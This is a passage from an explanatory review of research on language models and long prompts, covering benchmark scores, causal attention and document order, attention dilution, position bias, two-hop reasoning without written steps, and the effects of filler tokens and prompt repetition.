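The scores also depend on whether a model answers. On 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before giving an answer. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5.2 often replied that the task was impossible. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right. The older GPT-5 got a smaller share of its attempts right, 45%, but scored higher overall because it attempted 83% of the questions.

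The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, with questions such as how many times the players rolled dice. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7 on single episodes of about 55,000 tokens and 54.1 on inputs of 175,000 tokens.

Newer models still lose accuracy on the synthetic lists. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) found that GPT-5.4's Oolong score fell from 71.8 at 10,000 tokens to 47.9 at 320,000. On RULER, which mostly tests finding facts, it scored 95.4 at both lengths. Each Oolong score is rough because there were only 30 questions per length, but the score fell at almost every step across six lengths. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) reported 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol at 128,000 tokens. It used 50 questions, too few to distinguish this result from Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4.

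GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to between 70% and 86% when it could use tools to search the text, run code or call a model on smaller pieces, instead of doing everything in one reading. The best of the four sets of tools, mini-swe-agent, cost $0.22 per question, compared with $0.69 for reading the list directly.

Dividing the work can compensate for using a much smaller model. Sandlund trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to split a list among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and combine their results. Its score fell from 60.6 at 10,000 tokens to 47.0 at 320,000, by which point it was level with GPT-5.4. The copies still made labelling and merging mistakes, which accumulated as the list grew.

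Ordinary software can also count the items. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, had a program record each relevant item in a two-kilobyte summary and use it to estimate the number of different items. On 174 questions, this raised accuracy over direct reading by 63 points for a Qwen model and 56 for a Gemma model. Building the summary from up to 256 separate pieces of text gave exactly the same result as building it in one pass through the whole text.

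## Why length and order matter inside the model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a state, and revises that state in a series of layers. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 of them. In each layer, attention lets a token's state take in information from other tokens. Under causal attention, the state $h_t$ of the token in place $t$ depends only on the prompt up to that place:

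$$h_t = f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

Suppose the book's document comes first in the Red Tree prompt. When the model processes "Tan" in the film's document, attention can bring in the fact that Tan wrote *The Red Tree*. The states for the award can then encode that the award went to a film by the book's author.

If the film's document comes first, its states can't record this, but the model can still make the connection in two other places. The name "Tan" in the book's document comes after the film's document, so its state can include information about the award. The last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer, can draw on both documents, whichever comes first. Causal attention therefore removes some routes to the answer but leaves others, and only experiments can show how much models depend on the missing ones.

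### Putting the passage after the options

Ok and Lee tested how accuracy changes when a model processes text before the information needed to judge it. They gave 21 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a passage, and took the most probable option letter as each model's answer. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Every model scored lower with the passage last, by 10 to 19 points.

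When the passage comes after the options, the options' hidden states contain no information from it. The model has to compare the options with the passage at the last token, in the single pass that produces the answer. A good enough model could do this, because the last token can attend to the whole prompt. Ok and Lee argue that current models do it badly.

Ok and Lee considered two other explanations for the gap. One is that models saw the passage-first layout more often in training. This is less likely because the gap was almost the same in nine base models (14.7 points) and in versions of them trained to follow instructions (14.1), and five worked examples of the passage-last layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. It remains possible, since both versions of a model share the same earlier training on ordinary text. The other explanation is that models forget the options while processing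 the passage. But when asked to repeat the options, models were slightly more accurate with the passage last (94.7% against 93.5%), so forgetting can't explain the gap.

If causal attention is responsible, models without it should do about equally well in both layouts. Four Flan-T5 models, which process the prompt with two-way attention, lost an average of only 2.3 points with the passage last. In six older encoder-only models such as BERT, which use two-way attention throughout, the difference was about zero. However, these six models scored 21% to 24%, no better than guessing among four options, so putting the passage last could hardly have lowered their scores.

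Dream, a newer model with two-way attention within blocks of text, is better evidence because it can do the task. Its two versions scored between 77% and 80% in both layouts. FalconMamba-7B, which doesn't use attention but processes text strictly from left to right, lost 18 to 19 points, so the cause may be left-to-right processing in general. But these models also differ in their training, so changing one thing inside a single model is a stronger test.

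Ok and Lee made three such changes. With the passage first, they blocked attention from the options to the passage. With the passage last, they made two separate changes. In one, they replaced the options' states with those the same model had computed with the passage first. In the other, they repeated the options after the passage. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points. The family averages are calculated from the results for each model.

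| Change | Llama (6 models) | Qwen (11) | Gemma (4) | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the passage from first to last | −13.1 | −15.7 | −14.4 | −14.7 |
| Passage first, block attention to it | −12.6 | −40.1 | −11.5 | −26.8 |
| Passage last, replace the options' states | −1.0 | +9.2 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Passage last, repeat the options after it | +7.7 | +7.4 | +11.2 | +8.2 |

Blocking attention lowered average accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. In the Llama and Gemma models, it did about as much harm as moving the passage, as the causal-attention explanation predicts. It did far more harm in the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5% on the science questions in SciQ, although it scored 93.3% on them with the passage last. The block must have disrupted the Qwen models in some other way, so the overall fall of 26.8 points overstates the evidence for that explanation. The paper's main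 text gives similar falls for all three families, which doesn't match its results for each model.

Replacing the options' states raised average accuracy to 60.5%, but it didn't help the Llama models. Repeating the options raised accuracy to 62.8% and helped every model, though it also put the options right before the answer. These interventions show that giving the options access to the passage can recover part of the loss, but not that lack of access explains all of it.

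Written reasoning, whose tokens can draw on the whole prompt, reduced the average gap between the two layouts from 14.7 points to 7.5. Accuracy was also lower in this test, which used a different scoring method, so there was less room for a gap. But the gap also shrank as a share of the passage-first layout's accuracy above guessing, from about 33% to 23%. In Gemini 3 Flash, written reasoning reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0 and raised accuracy in both layouts.

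Some other results fit the explanation less well. The gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A and 9.9 when it was option D. Ok and Lee suggest that the gap is smaller for D because D is nearest the passage, but D's tokens can't attend to the passage either. A model that tends to choose D when its confidence is low would produce the same pattern. Ok and Lee also found larger gaps with longer passages, but the question sets differ in other ways. SciQ, for example, had short passages and a small gap, but models also answered 87% of its questions correctly even with the passage last.

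### Where the question goes

With causal attention, putting the question first lets the passage's tokens attend to it, which might help the model pick out the relevant sentence. If the question comes last, its tokens can attend to the passage instead, so causal attention alone doesn't determine which position is better.

In Ok and Lee's tests, ten models answered questions from SQuAD 2.0 in their own words. Their average F1 score was 61.2 when the passage came before the question and 49.5 when it came after. Without the passage they scored 17.3, so they clearly used it in both positions. This weakens Ok and Lee's conclusion that a passage placed last is effectively inaccessible.

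Adding four distractor passages widened the gap to 15.1 points (39.9 against 24.7). The F1 scores probably also reflect the form of the answers, since with the question last, Qwen2.5-7B scored below a model from the same family with a fourteenth of its parameters.

None of this directly tests two documents in different orders. The best evidence is Huang and colleagues' finding that training with two-way attention reduced the preference for forward order. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also uses two-way attention within logic problems to make models less sensitive to the order of the premises.

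### How added tokens dilute attention

Order effects can occur in a prompt of two sentences, so they don't explain why long prompts are harder. One explanation for that is attention dilution. In each layer, attention gives every available token a score $s$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A token's weight determines how much of its information gets through. If a needed token scores 8 above each of $n$ other tokens, its weight is

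$$w = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + n}$$

| Other tokens | Weight of the needed token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 |

The needed token's lead is the same in every row. To keep half the weight with $n$ other tokens in the prompt, it would need a lead of $\ln n$, which is 10.3 for 30,000 other tokens and 13.8 for a million. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that if scores are limited to a fixed range, attention can't stay concentrated on one token as the prompt grows.

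According to the same paper, a small weight doesn't always change the result. A layer can discard the padding tokens' contribution, and a later step can restore the needed token's share by rescaling the state. Dilution does harm when the model can't separate the other tokens' contributions from the needed information.

The content of added text also matters, because in the formula a token that scores close to the needed one adds far more to the sum than one that scores far below it. Gao and colleagues measured these scores in prompts of 128,000 tokens, using the 1% to 2% of attention components that contribute most to finding relevant text. A token from a lookalike passage added about 340 times as much to the sum as a token from an easy distractor. When lookalikes made up 10% of the distractors, they accounted for about 97% of the distractors' total. If the ratio were the same when they made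 up 1%, they would account for 77%.

As lookalikes replaced more of the other text, the ratio fell to about 60, so each further one mattered less. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the first few lookalikes often cause most of the harm. The scores were measured, but it is still an inference that diluted attention leads to wrong answers.

One proposed remedy makes the needed token's lead grow with the prompt. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies every score by a constant times the logarithm of the number of tokens. If this turns a lead of 8 into a lead of $1.5 \ln n$, the weight becomes

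$$\frac{n^{1.5}}{n^{1.5} + n} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n} + 1}$$

The weight is then 0.91 with 100 other tokens and 0.99 with 30,000. The method helps only when the needed token already scores highest, because it would strengthen a higher-scoring lookalike just as much. Another approach in the paper is to score whole documents first and let the model attend only to the few that score highest.

Models still lost accuracy when Du and colleagues hid the padding from attention. Dilution can't explain that loss, because hidden tokens drop out of the sum in the softmax formula, leaving $n$ as small as in the short prompt.

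### Distances that are rare in training

The hidden padding still left the evidence far from the question. Most large open models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. If a distance was rare in training, the model may not have learned to use information from that far away.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, showed how rare long distances are. In a training text of $L$ tokens, the number of pairs that are $i$ tokens apart is

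$$f(i) = L - i$$

A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Even if every training text were that length, pairs at least 1,536 tokens apart would make up about 6% of all pairs. In a common training dataset, where many texts are shorter, the share was under 5%.

The researchers trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on texts of up to 4,096. They then measured the longest prompt in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer texts reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But when each model reached 1,280 tokens, its training had included about 100 billion pairs of tokens that far apart. How often a distance occurs in training therefore seems to matter more than the maximum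 length of the training texts, though two small models are limited evidence.

They also replaced rare distances with common ones in trained models. In their example with nine tokens, the distances 6, 7 and 8 were too rare in training. The method discards those three and reuses smaller distances for the most distant tokens. A token eight places back is then treated as about five places back, while nearby tokens keep their normal distances. Without further training, this raised scores on the hidden-number test by an average of 18 points across seven open models. The result supports the explanation, but the method also makes distant tokens seem closer, which could help even if rarity weren't the problem.

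Unfamiliar distances could explain at least some of the loss with hidden padding, although, as Liu objected, a long run of missing positions is also unfamiliar. These distances can't explain the loss when Du and colleagues put visible blank space before the evidence and question together, because the evidence was then as close to the question as in the short prompt. The blank tokens could have diluted attention there, so the two experiments may have different explanations.

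### Why facts at the start and end have an advantage

Causal attention can give early tokens more weight even when no token is more relevant than another. For example, if each token in a three-token prompt spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it, the last token's state draws equally on all three after one layer. In the second layer, the last token attends to states that already include information from earlier tokens. The first token therefore reaches it by three routes: directly, through the second token, and through the last token's own first-layer state.

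The description so far leaves out the residual connection, a standard part of the design that adds attention's output to the token's existing state instead of replacing it. The table shows how much each token influences the last token's state, and the third row shows this influence if each token keeps half of its own state in every layer.

| Model | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
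| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, keeping half of each state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The third row already has the U shape of the curves in "Lost in the Middle". *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the second row to many layers with a theorem. With attention alone, nearly all the influence goes to the first token as layers are added. Real models don't behave this way, so the theorem leaves something out.

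Chowdhury added the residual connection and derived a U-shaped curve for an untrained model. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model matched the curve closely (rank correlation 0.99), and removing the position encoding made almost no difference. The trained version kept the overall U shape, with added peaks that could occur where one document ended and another began.

The balance between the two effects depends on how much of its own state each token keeps in each layer. The table assumes a fixed half. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found this unrealistic for models with dozens of layers, because it still gives the first token nearly all the influence. When they instead used the amount measured in each layer of ten trained models, their predictions differed from the measured influence by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0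 to 1, compared with 0.60 for the fixed half.

They also strengthened or weakened attention inside six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the shift in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence about influence, measured by how strongly a small change in a token affects the output. However, neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues tested whether the U shape in influence causes the U shape in accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that question for future work.

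Position encoding can add to the advantage of late tokens. ALiBi, an encoding used in some models, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding can also weaken attention to distant tokens, but more gradually. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. Adding layers increased the networks' preference for early items, and both encodings reduced it.

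Training data also matters. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on lists, accuracy followed a U shape if the answer was always first or last and the networks had position encoding, but not if the answer was equally likely to be anywhere. Networks with causal attention but no position encoding learned to favor only the first position. In these small networks, the design alone wasn't enough to produce the dip in the middle.

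Salvatore, Wang and Zhang's *Lost in the Middle* reports a similar result with lists of 64 words. The researchers trained models from scratch to repeat the whole list in any order, to repeat only the last few words, or to do both. Models trained only to repeat the whole list tended to begin at its start, while those trained only on the last few words did best near the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled words near the start and end more accurately than those in the middle. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on both tasks recalled nearly every word, but tended to begin at one end of the list or the other.

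A T5 model with two-way attention showed no preference for the start, which again suggests that left-to-right processing causes that preference. The researchers also disrupted layers in which the first token attracts most of the attention, a pattern known as an attention sink. This removed the advantage of the start, but the GPT-2 models also recalled less of the list overall. These layers are therefore important for recall, but it is less clear whether they specifically cause the position effect.

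These theories are compatible. A model's design may give the start and end more influence, and training may strengthen or offset this. That could explain why newer models with the same basic design show a much smaller dip. But nobody has retrained a large commercial model on different data to check, so the explanation is still an inference for those models.

### Why the first hop has to finish early

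Each token passes through the layers only once. To answer a two-hop question without written reasoning, a model has to find the bridge entity and then use it before the last layer. If it finds the bridge entity too late, the remaining layers may be unable to complete the second hop. When a model writes the bridge entity down, the new token passes through all the layers from the beginning.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this with questions that models answer from memory, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" To find out what a hidden state represented, they copied it into a separate prompt that made the model describe it. When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity (here John Lennon) was first readable at about layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer at about layer 17.

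They then took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts, and copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one. This gave the model more layers to finish the second hop. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer, which shows that more processing can correct some errors. But the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted any success, so some of the right answers may be due to luck. Choosing the layers this way also requires knowing the answer.

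*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar sequence. There was strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose only after that. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer was often readable before the bridge. For four-hop questions, the answer was readable at Llama 3's last token from about layer 4 on average, while the entities leading to it first appeared there at layers 6 to 19. A model may sometimes connect the first entity to the answer without working through the steps between them.

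Even if a model finishes the first hop early, it may still fail at the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that an internal state suited to producing the name "John Lennon" may not be suited to looking up facts about him.

A theorem in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) sets a minimum number of layers $L$ for $k$ hops:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

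Here $p$ is the number of bits per number in a state, $d$ is the length of the state, and $H$ is the number of attention components in each layer. The proof uses causal attention. In a question like the one about "Imagine", "spouse" and "performer" come before the song, so the model first processes them before it reaches the song's title. The theorem also assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the song. With $p = 16$, $d = 4096$ and $H = 32$, the minimum is one layer per roughly 17 million hops, so this bound doesn't explain why real models fail at two hops.

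Those studies concern facts that models learned in training. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined facts given in the prompt. They trained a three-layer model on prompts with five separate two-hop chains, each made of one fact linking A to B and another linking B to C. Each prompt ended with the first entity of one chain, and the model had to name that chain's last entity. Early in training, the model guessed among the five possible answers. After about 800 training steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

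After the first layer, the trained model completed one hop per layer. In the first layer, the state of B in the first fact took in information from A, and the state of C in the second fact took in information from the B beside it. In the second layer, the last token attended to the B that carried information from A and copied B. In the third, it used B to find C. This method needs $k + 1$ layers for $k$ hops. A known alternative needs far fewer layers for long chains, but the model didn't learn it.

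Guo and colleagues found that three pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters could also join two facts when the prompt contained nothing else. When the prompt included a distracting chain of facts as well, the models guessed between the chains. A little extra training stopped the guessing. The researchers infer that these larger models work the same way as the small one, but they did not trace each step inside the larger models.

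In the small model, both lookups happen at the last token, which can attend to every fact. The order of the two facts should therefore not affect this method, although Guo and colleagues tested only prompts with the first hop first. If larger models join facts mainly in this way, that would explain why Huang and colleagues found so little average difference between forward and backward order before extra training. Order should matter more when a model joins the facts while still processing the documents.

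## Answering at once and reasoning in writing

A model that reasons in writing can copy out the facts in the order it needs, as in the Red Tree example. The order of the facts in the prompt should therefore matter less than when the model answers at once.

Writing out its reasoning also gives a model more steps of computation. When a model with $L$ layers answers at once, information passes through at most $L$ layers on its way to the answer, however long the prompt is. Each written token re-enters the model at the first layer, so $T$ written tokens raise the limit to $(T+1)L$. For a model with 32 layers, writing a ten-token sentence first raises the limit from 32 to 352.

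Written reasoning can still fail if the model doesn't find the facts. Suppose it copies each of $k$ needed facts correctly with probability $q$, independently, and then joins the copies correctly with probability $j$. Its accuracy is

$$q^k j$$

Because the model joins the facts using its own copy of them, $j$ should hardly depend on their order in the prompt. But $q$ can still depend on where the facts are and what surrounds them. A model may also stop before it has gone through everything, as most models did with the lists of 2,000 items.

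### Counting with reasoning on and off

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered 1 to 20 short records through texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count the records. Ten of their 12 comparisons used the same model with its thinking mode on and off. The other two used separate versions of a model.

Averaged over all record counts and text lengths, thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Without thinking, median accuracy in the shortest texts fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with 20. The table shows the results of four small models on texts with five records. Each score is based on 30 prompts.

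| Model | 1,000 tokens, thinking off / on | 20,000 tokens, thinking off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.7% / 100% | 33.3% / 43.3% |
| Nemotron v2 9B | 40.0% / 100% | 3.3% / 33.3% |
| Nemotron 3 4B | 46.7% / 96.7% | 13.3% / 73.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73.3% / 96.7% | 16.7% / 70.0% |

With thinking, the models almost solved the task in short texts, but all four lost at least 23 points in long ones. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the chance of missing a record at each step. If a model misses each record 2% of the time, it counts five records correctly in 90% of texts and 20 records in 67%. If the longer text raises the miss rate to 5%, those figures fall to 77% and 36%.

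When Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B answered at once, the attention components that look up records spread their attention over most of the records at the same time. When the models reasoned in writing, such components mainly attended to the next record on the list.

After a model had written its list, the researchers erased its internal states for either the records in the prompt or the list. Erasing the states for the prompt's records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the states for the list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. This is good evidence that the models took the count from the list they had written, which should weaken order effects. However, the experiment varied only length and the number of records, not their order.

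For order itself, the closest comparison is Ok and Lee's, in which written reasoning narrowed the gap between question layouts without closing it.

In Rodionov and colleagues' tests, irrelevant text from Shakespeare's plays shortened written reasoning more than ordinary replies. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, it shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 53% with thinking on and its replies by 19% with thinking off. That comparison covers only length, but the researchers also measured accuracy for two versions of Olmo 3 7B. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.2% for the version trained to reason and from 91.2% to 89.8% for the ordinary one. The reasoning version kept most of its lead, and the difference between the two losses is small enough to be chance.

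### Two facts learned together or apart

Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans used invented facts so that a model couldn't already know the answers. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

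The researchers used fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, to teach 693 such pairs to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models how to join facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

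The models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they reasoned in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, assigned the right answer about the same probability as a random answer from the test.

Llama 3 8B could join the facts without written reasoning or fine-tuning when both were in the prompt, even though the prompt also contained ten other pairs. The researchers describe its accuracy as non-zero, but picking one of the eleven cities at random would score 9%. Guo and colleagues found that models of about this size guessed when a prompt contained a distracting chain, so these models can join facts when both are in the prompt, but not reliably.

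The facts came in random order. In a sample prompt from *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the facts are in backward order, with Hay's birthplace before the marriage. Because the experiment mixed both orders, its average can't show whether forward order helped.

Llama could also combine two facts it had learned from the same training document. But when the researchers put facts about ten other pairs between them, accuracy fell to chance.

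In another experiment, only the first fact was invented, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language. The second was real and tested Llama's existing knowledge, such as who created the language. Llama recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, but when answering at once it got only roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right. It would have scored about 65% if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, so it did so in roughly a third of those cases.

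In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) traced much of this kind of failure to how fine-tuning stores a fact. Shi changed facts about real people, such as a person's citizenship, and then asked questions such as who leads that person's country. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters recalled at least 97% of the new facts, but when answering at once, they got only 30% of these two-hop questions correct. With the original facts, they got 51% to 54% correct.

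Shi then replaced the model's internal state for "that person's country" with its state after reading the new country's name. On fill-in versions of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from at most 28% to at least 54%. The model could still do the second hop, but fine-tuning had stored the new fact in a form that it could state but not use for that hop. Putting the fact in the prompt may avoid this problem, because the model then reads the country's name. But Shi's models had already learned about the countries, so the result doesn't fully explain why models fail when both facts are new.

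### Newer models answering from memory

How well a model combines facts without written reasoning also depends on the kind of fact that connects them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine the facts in 80% of cases when the connecting fact was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

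The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on questions that often require finding a number first, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. In some runs, the prompt also listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, which is text without useful content.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
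|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than GPT-4 even without filler, but its scores are less certain because users can't turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt started the reply for it and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He still put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. No model answering at once did much better than chance on four-hop questions, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of all questions correctly when it could reason in writing.

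Joining facts was much easier when they were in the prompt. Greenblatt's prompts to Opus 4.5 included tables of the possible facts for each hop, and repeated both the tables and the problem. Without written reasoning, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Each hop required only finding a matching entry in a table, so questions about ordinary documents may be harder.

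### How meaningless text can help

Filler also helps with mathematics. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. Adding a count to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, and giving the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6%, so either method closed only about an eighth of the gap.

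The benefit varied widely between models. These are results on 600 arithmetic problems:

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

Repetition was generally more reliable than filler. Gemini's drop in accuracy with filler may be partly due to the scoring, since some settings made it return reasoning more often. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models gained the most from counting to 100, while GLM-5 had no significant gain.

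Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested filler on problems whose facts were all in the prompt. Each problem consisted of a chain of equations, such as $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$, and a question about a value that depended on them. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Filler before the question did not help.

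The placement of filler matters because causal attention lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. The model can use filler after the question to work on the problem because that filler can draw on the question and the facts, whereas filler before the question can draw on neither. When Brauer and colleagues added filler after the question, DeepSeek's last token attended less to the question and more to the filler, which in turn attended to the question.

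To test whether the filler held useful information, researchers took pairs of addition problems that differed in one fact and copied the model's internal states at the filler tokens from the first problem into the second. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the first problem's answer 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

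Filler doesn't raise the limit of $L$ layers, because the model never feeds a result back in as a new token. Filler only adds positions where the model can work in parallel. This may be why filler helps much less than written reasoning.

Why did so many earlier experiments find that extra text lowers accuracy? They used more of it, put it elsewhere, or tested other tasks:

| Experiment | Added text | Where it went | Task | Change in accuracy |
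|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Counting to 300 | After the problem | Mathematics, answered at once | Opus 4.5: +6 points |
| Brauer and colleagues | Dots, numbers or letters | After the question | Equations, answered at once | DeepSeek V3: +30 points |
| Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg | Prompts padded to 3,000 tokens | Around the facts | Joining facts | Five-model average: −24 points |
| Du and colleagues | 30,000 blank tokens | Between evidence and question | Sums, exams and programming | Llama: −7 to −48 points |
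| Rodionov and colleagues | 64,000 tokens of plays | Before the problem | Olympiad mathematics, with reasoning | Five models: −2.5 to −9.8 points |

In the two experiments where extra text helped, the text was short and came after everything the model had to read, and the model couldn't write out its reasoning. A model that reasons in writing already has tokens to work with, so text before the problem mostly gives it more to ignore.

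The rows also differ in their models, so the table can't show how much each feature matters. Brauer and colleagues' comparison of filler before and after the question is stronger evidence because it used the same tasks for both. Too much filler can lower accuracy even when it is in the right place. GPT-4.1's arithmetic score fell from 15.8% without filler to 11.0% when the prompt included a count to 1,000.

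### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the whole prompt should help for the same reason as repeating the documents, because the model can use the first copy when it processes the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, a 2025 Google study, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The researchers used seven sets of problems and ran the three multiple-choice sets twice, once with the question first and once with the options first, which gave ten tests per model.

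When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. The threshold for significance was loose ($p < 0.1$), but if repetition made no difference, chance would produce only three or four significant gains and about as many losses.

Repetition improved multiple-choice accuracy more when the options came before the question. In that order, the model can't use the question when processing the options unless the prompt repeats it, so this result supports the explanation based on causal attention.

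The largest gains came from artificial tasks that the researchers designed to show the benefit of repetition. In one, a model reads 50 names and has to give the 25th. The request comes after the list, so the model first reads the names without any indication that it needs to count them. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%.

The researchers also replaced the second copy with periods, keeping the length the same, and found no improvement. This shows that the content of the second copy mattered. The result doesn't rule out Greenblatt's gains from filler, because the researchers tested mostly older models and told them to ignore the periods.

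Repeating only the question may not be enough, because the model still reads the facts only once. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested question repetition on HotpotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and found no effect on accuracy.

When the Google researchers asked models to think step by step, repeating the whole prompt produced five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. They expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt. The restatement already serves as a second copy, and the model can leave parts out or change their order.

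Repeating a short prompt doesn't lengthen the reply, and the researchers measured almost no extra delay. For long prompts, the extra computation grows quickly. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so doubling a prompt of $n$ tokens raises the number of comparisons from about $n^2$ to $(2n)^2 = 4n^2$. It also doubles the memory needed to store the prompt's internal states. The partial repetition in *PARTREP*, which repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the text before them, used 59% of the memory and 79% of the computation that full repetition needed to process the prompt.

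## How current models do on long prompts

Like Anthropic's current models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a context window of about a million tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists it as 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. OpenAI charges double for input when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. It rejects requests to turn off the model's reasoning, so order effects found in models that answer without reasoning first may not carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra.

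How well a model uses such a window depends on the task, and the best-known tests ask for quite different things.

### What the main tests ask

In the simplest test, a model answers a question about one sentence hidden in a long text on other subjects, as in Liu's test with secret codes. The sentence usually shares words with the question, so a model can find it by matching those words. Some 2026 models make no mistakes on these questions, even in very long prompts.

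NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the relevant text. For example, the text might say that Ana lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character has been to Paris. The model has to know already that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists NoLiMa among the tests on which models' performance collapses in long prompts. This fits Chroma's finding that accuracy fell faster when the answer resembled the question less.

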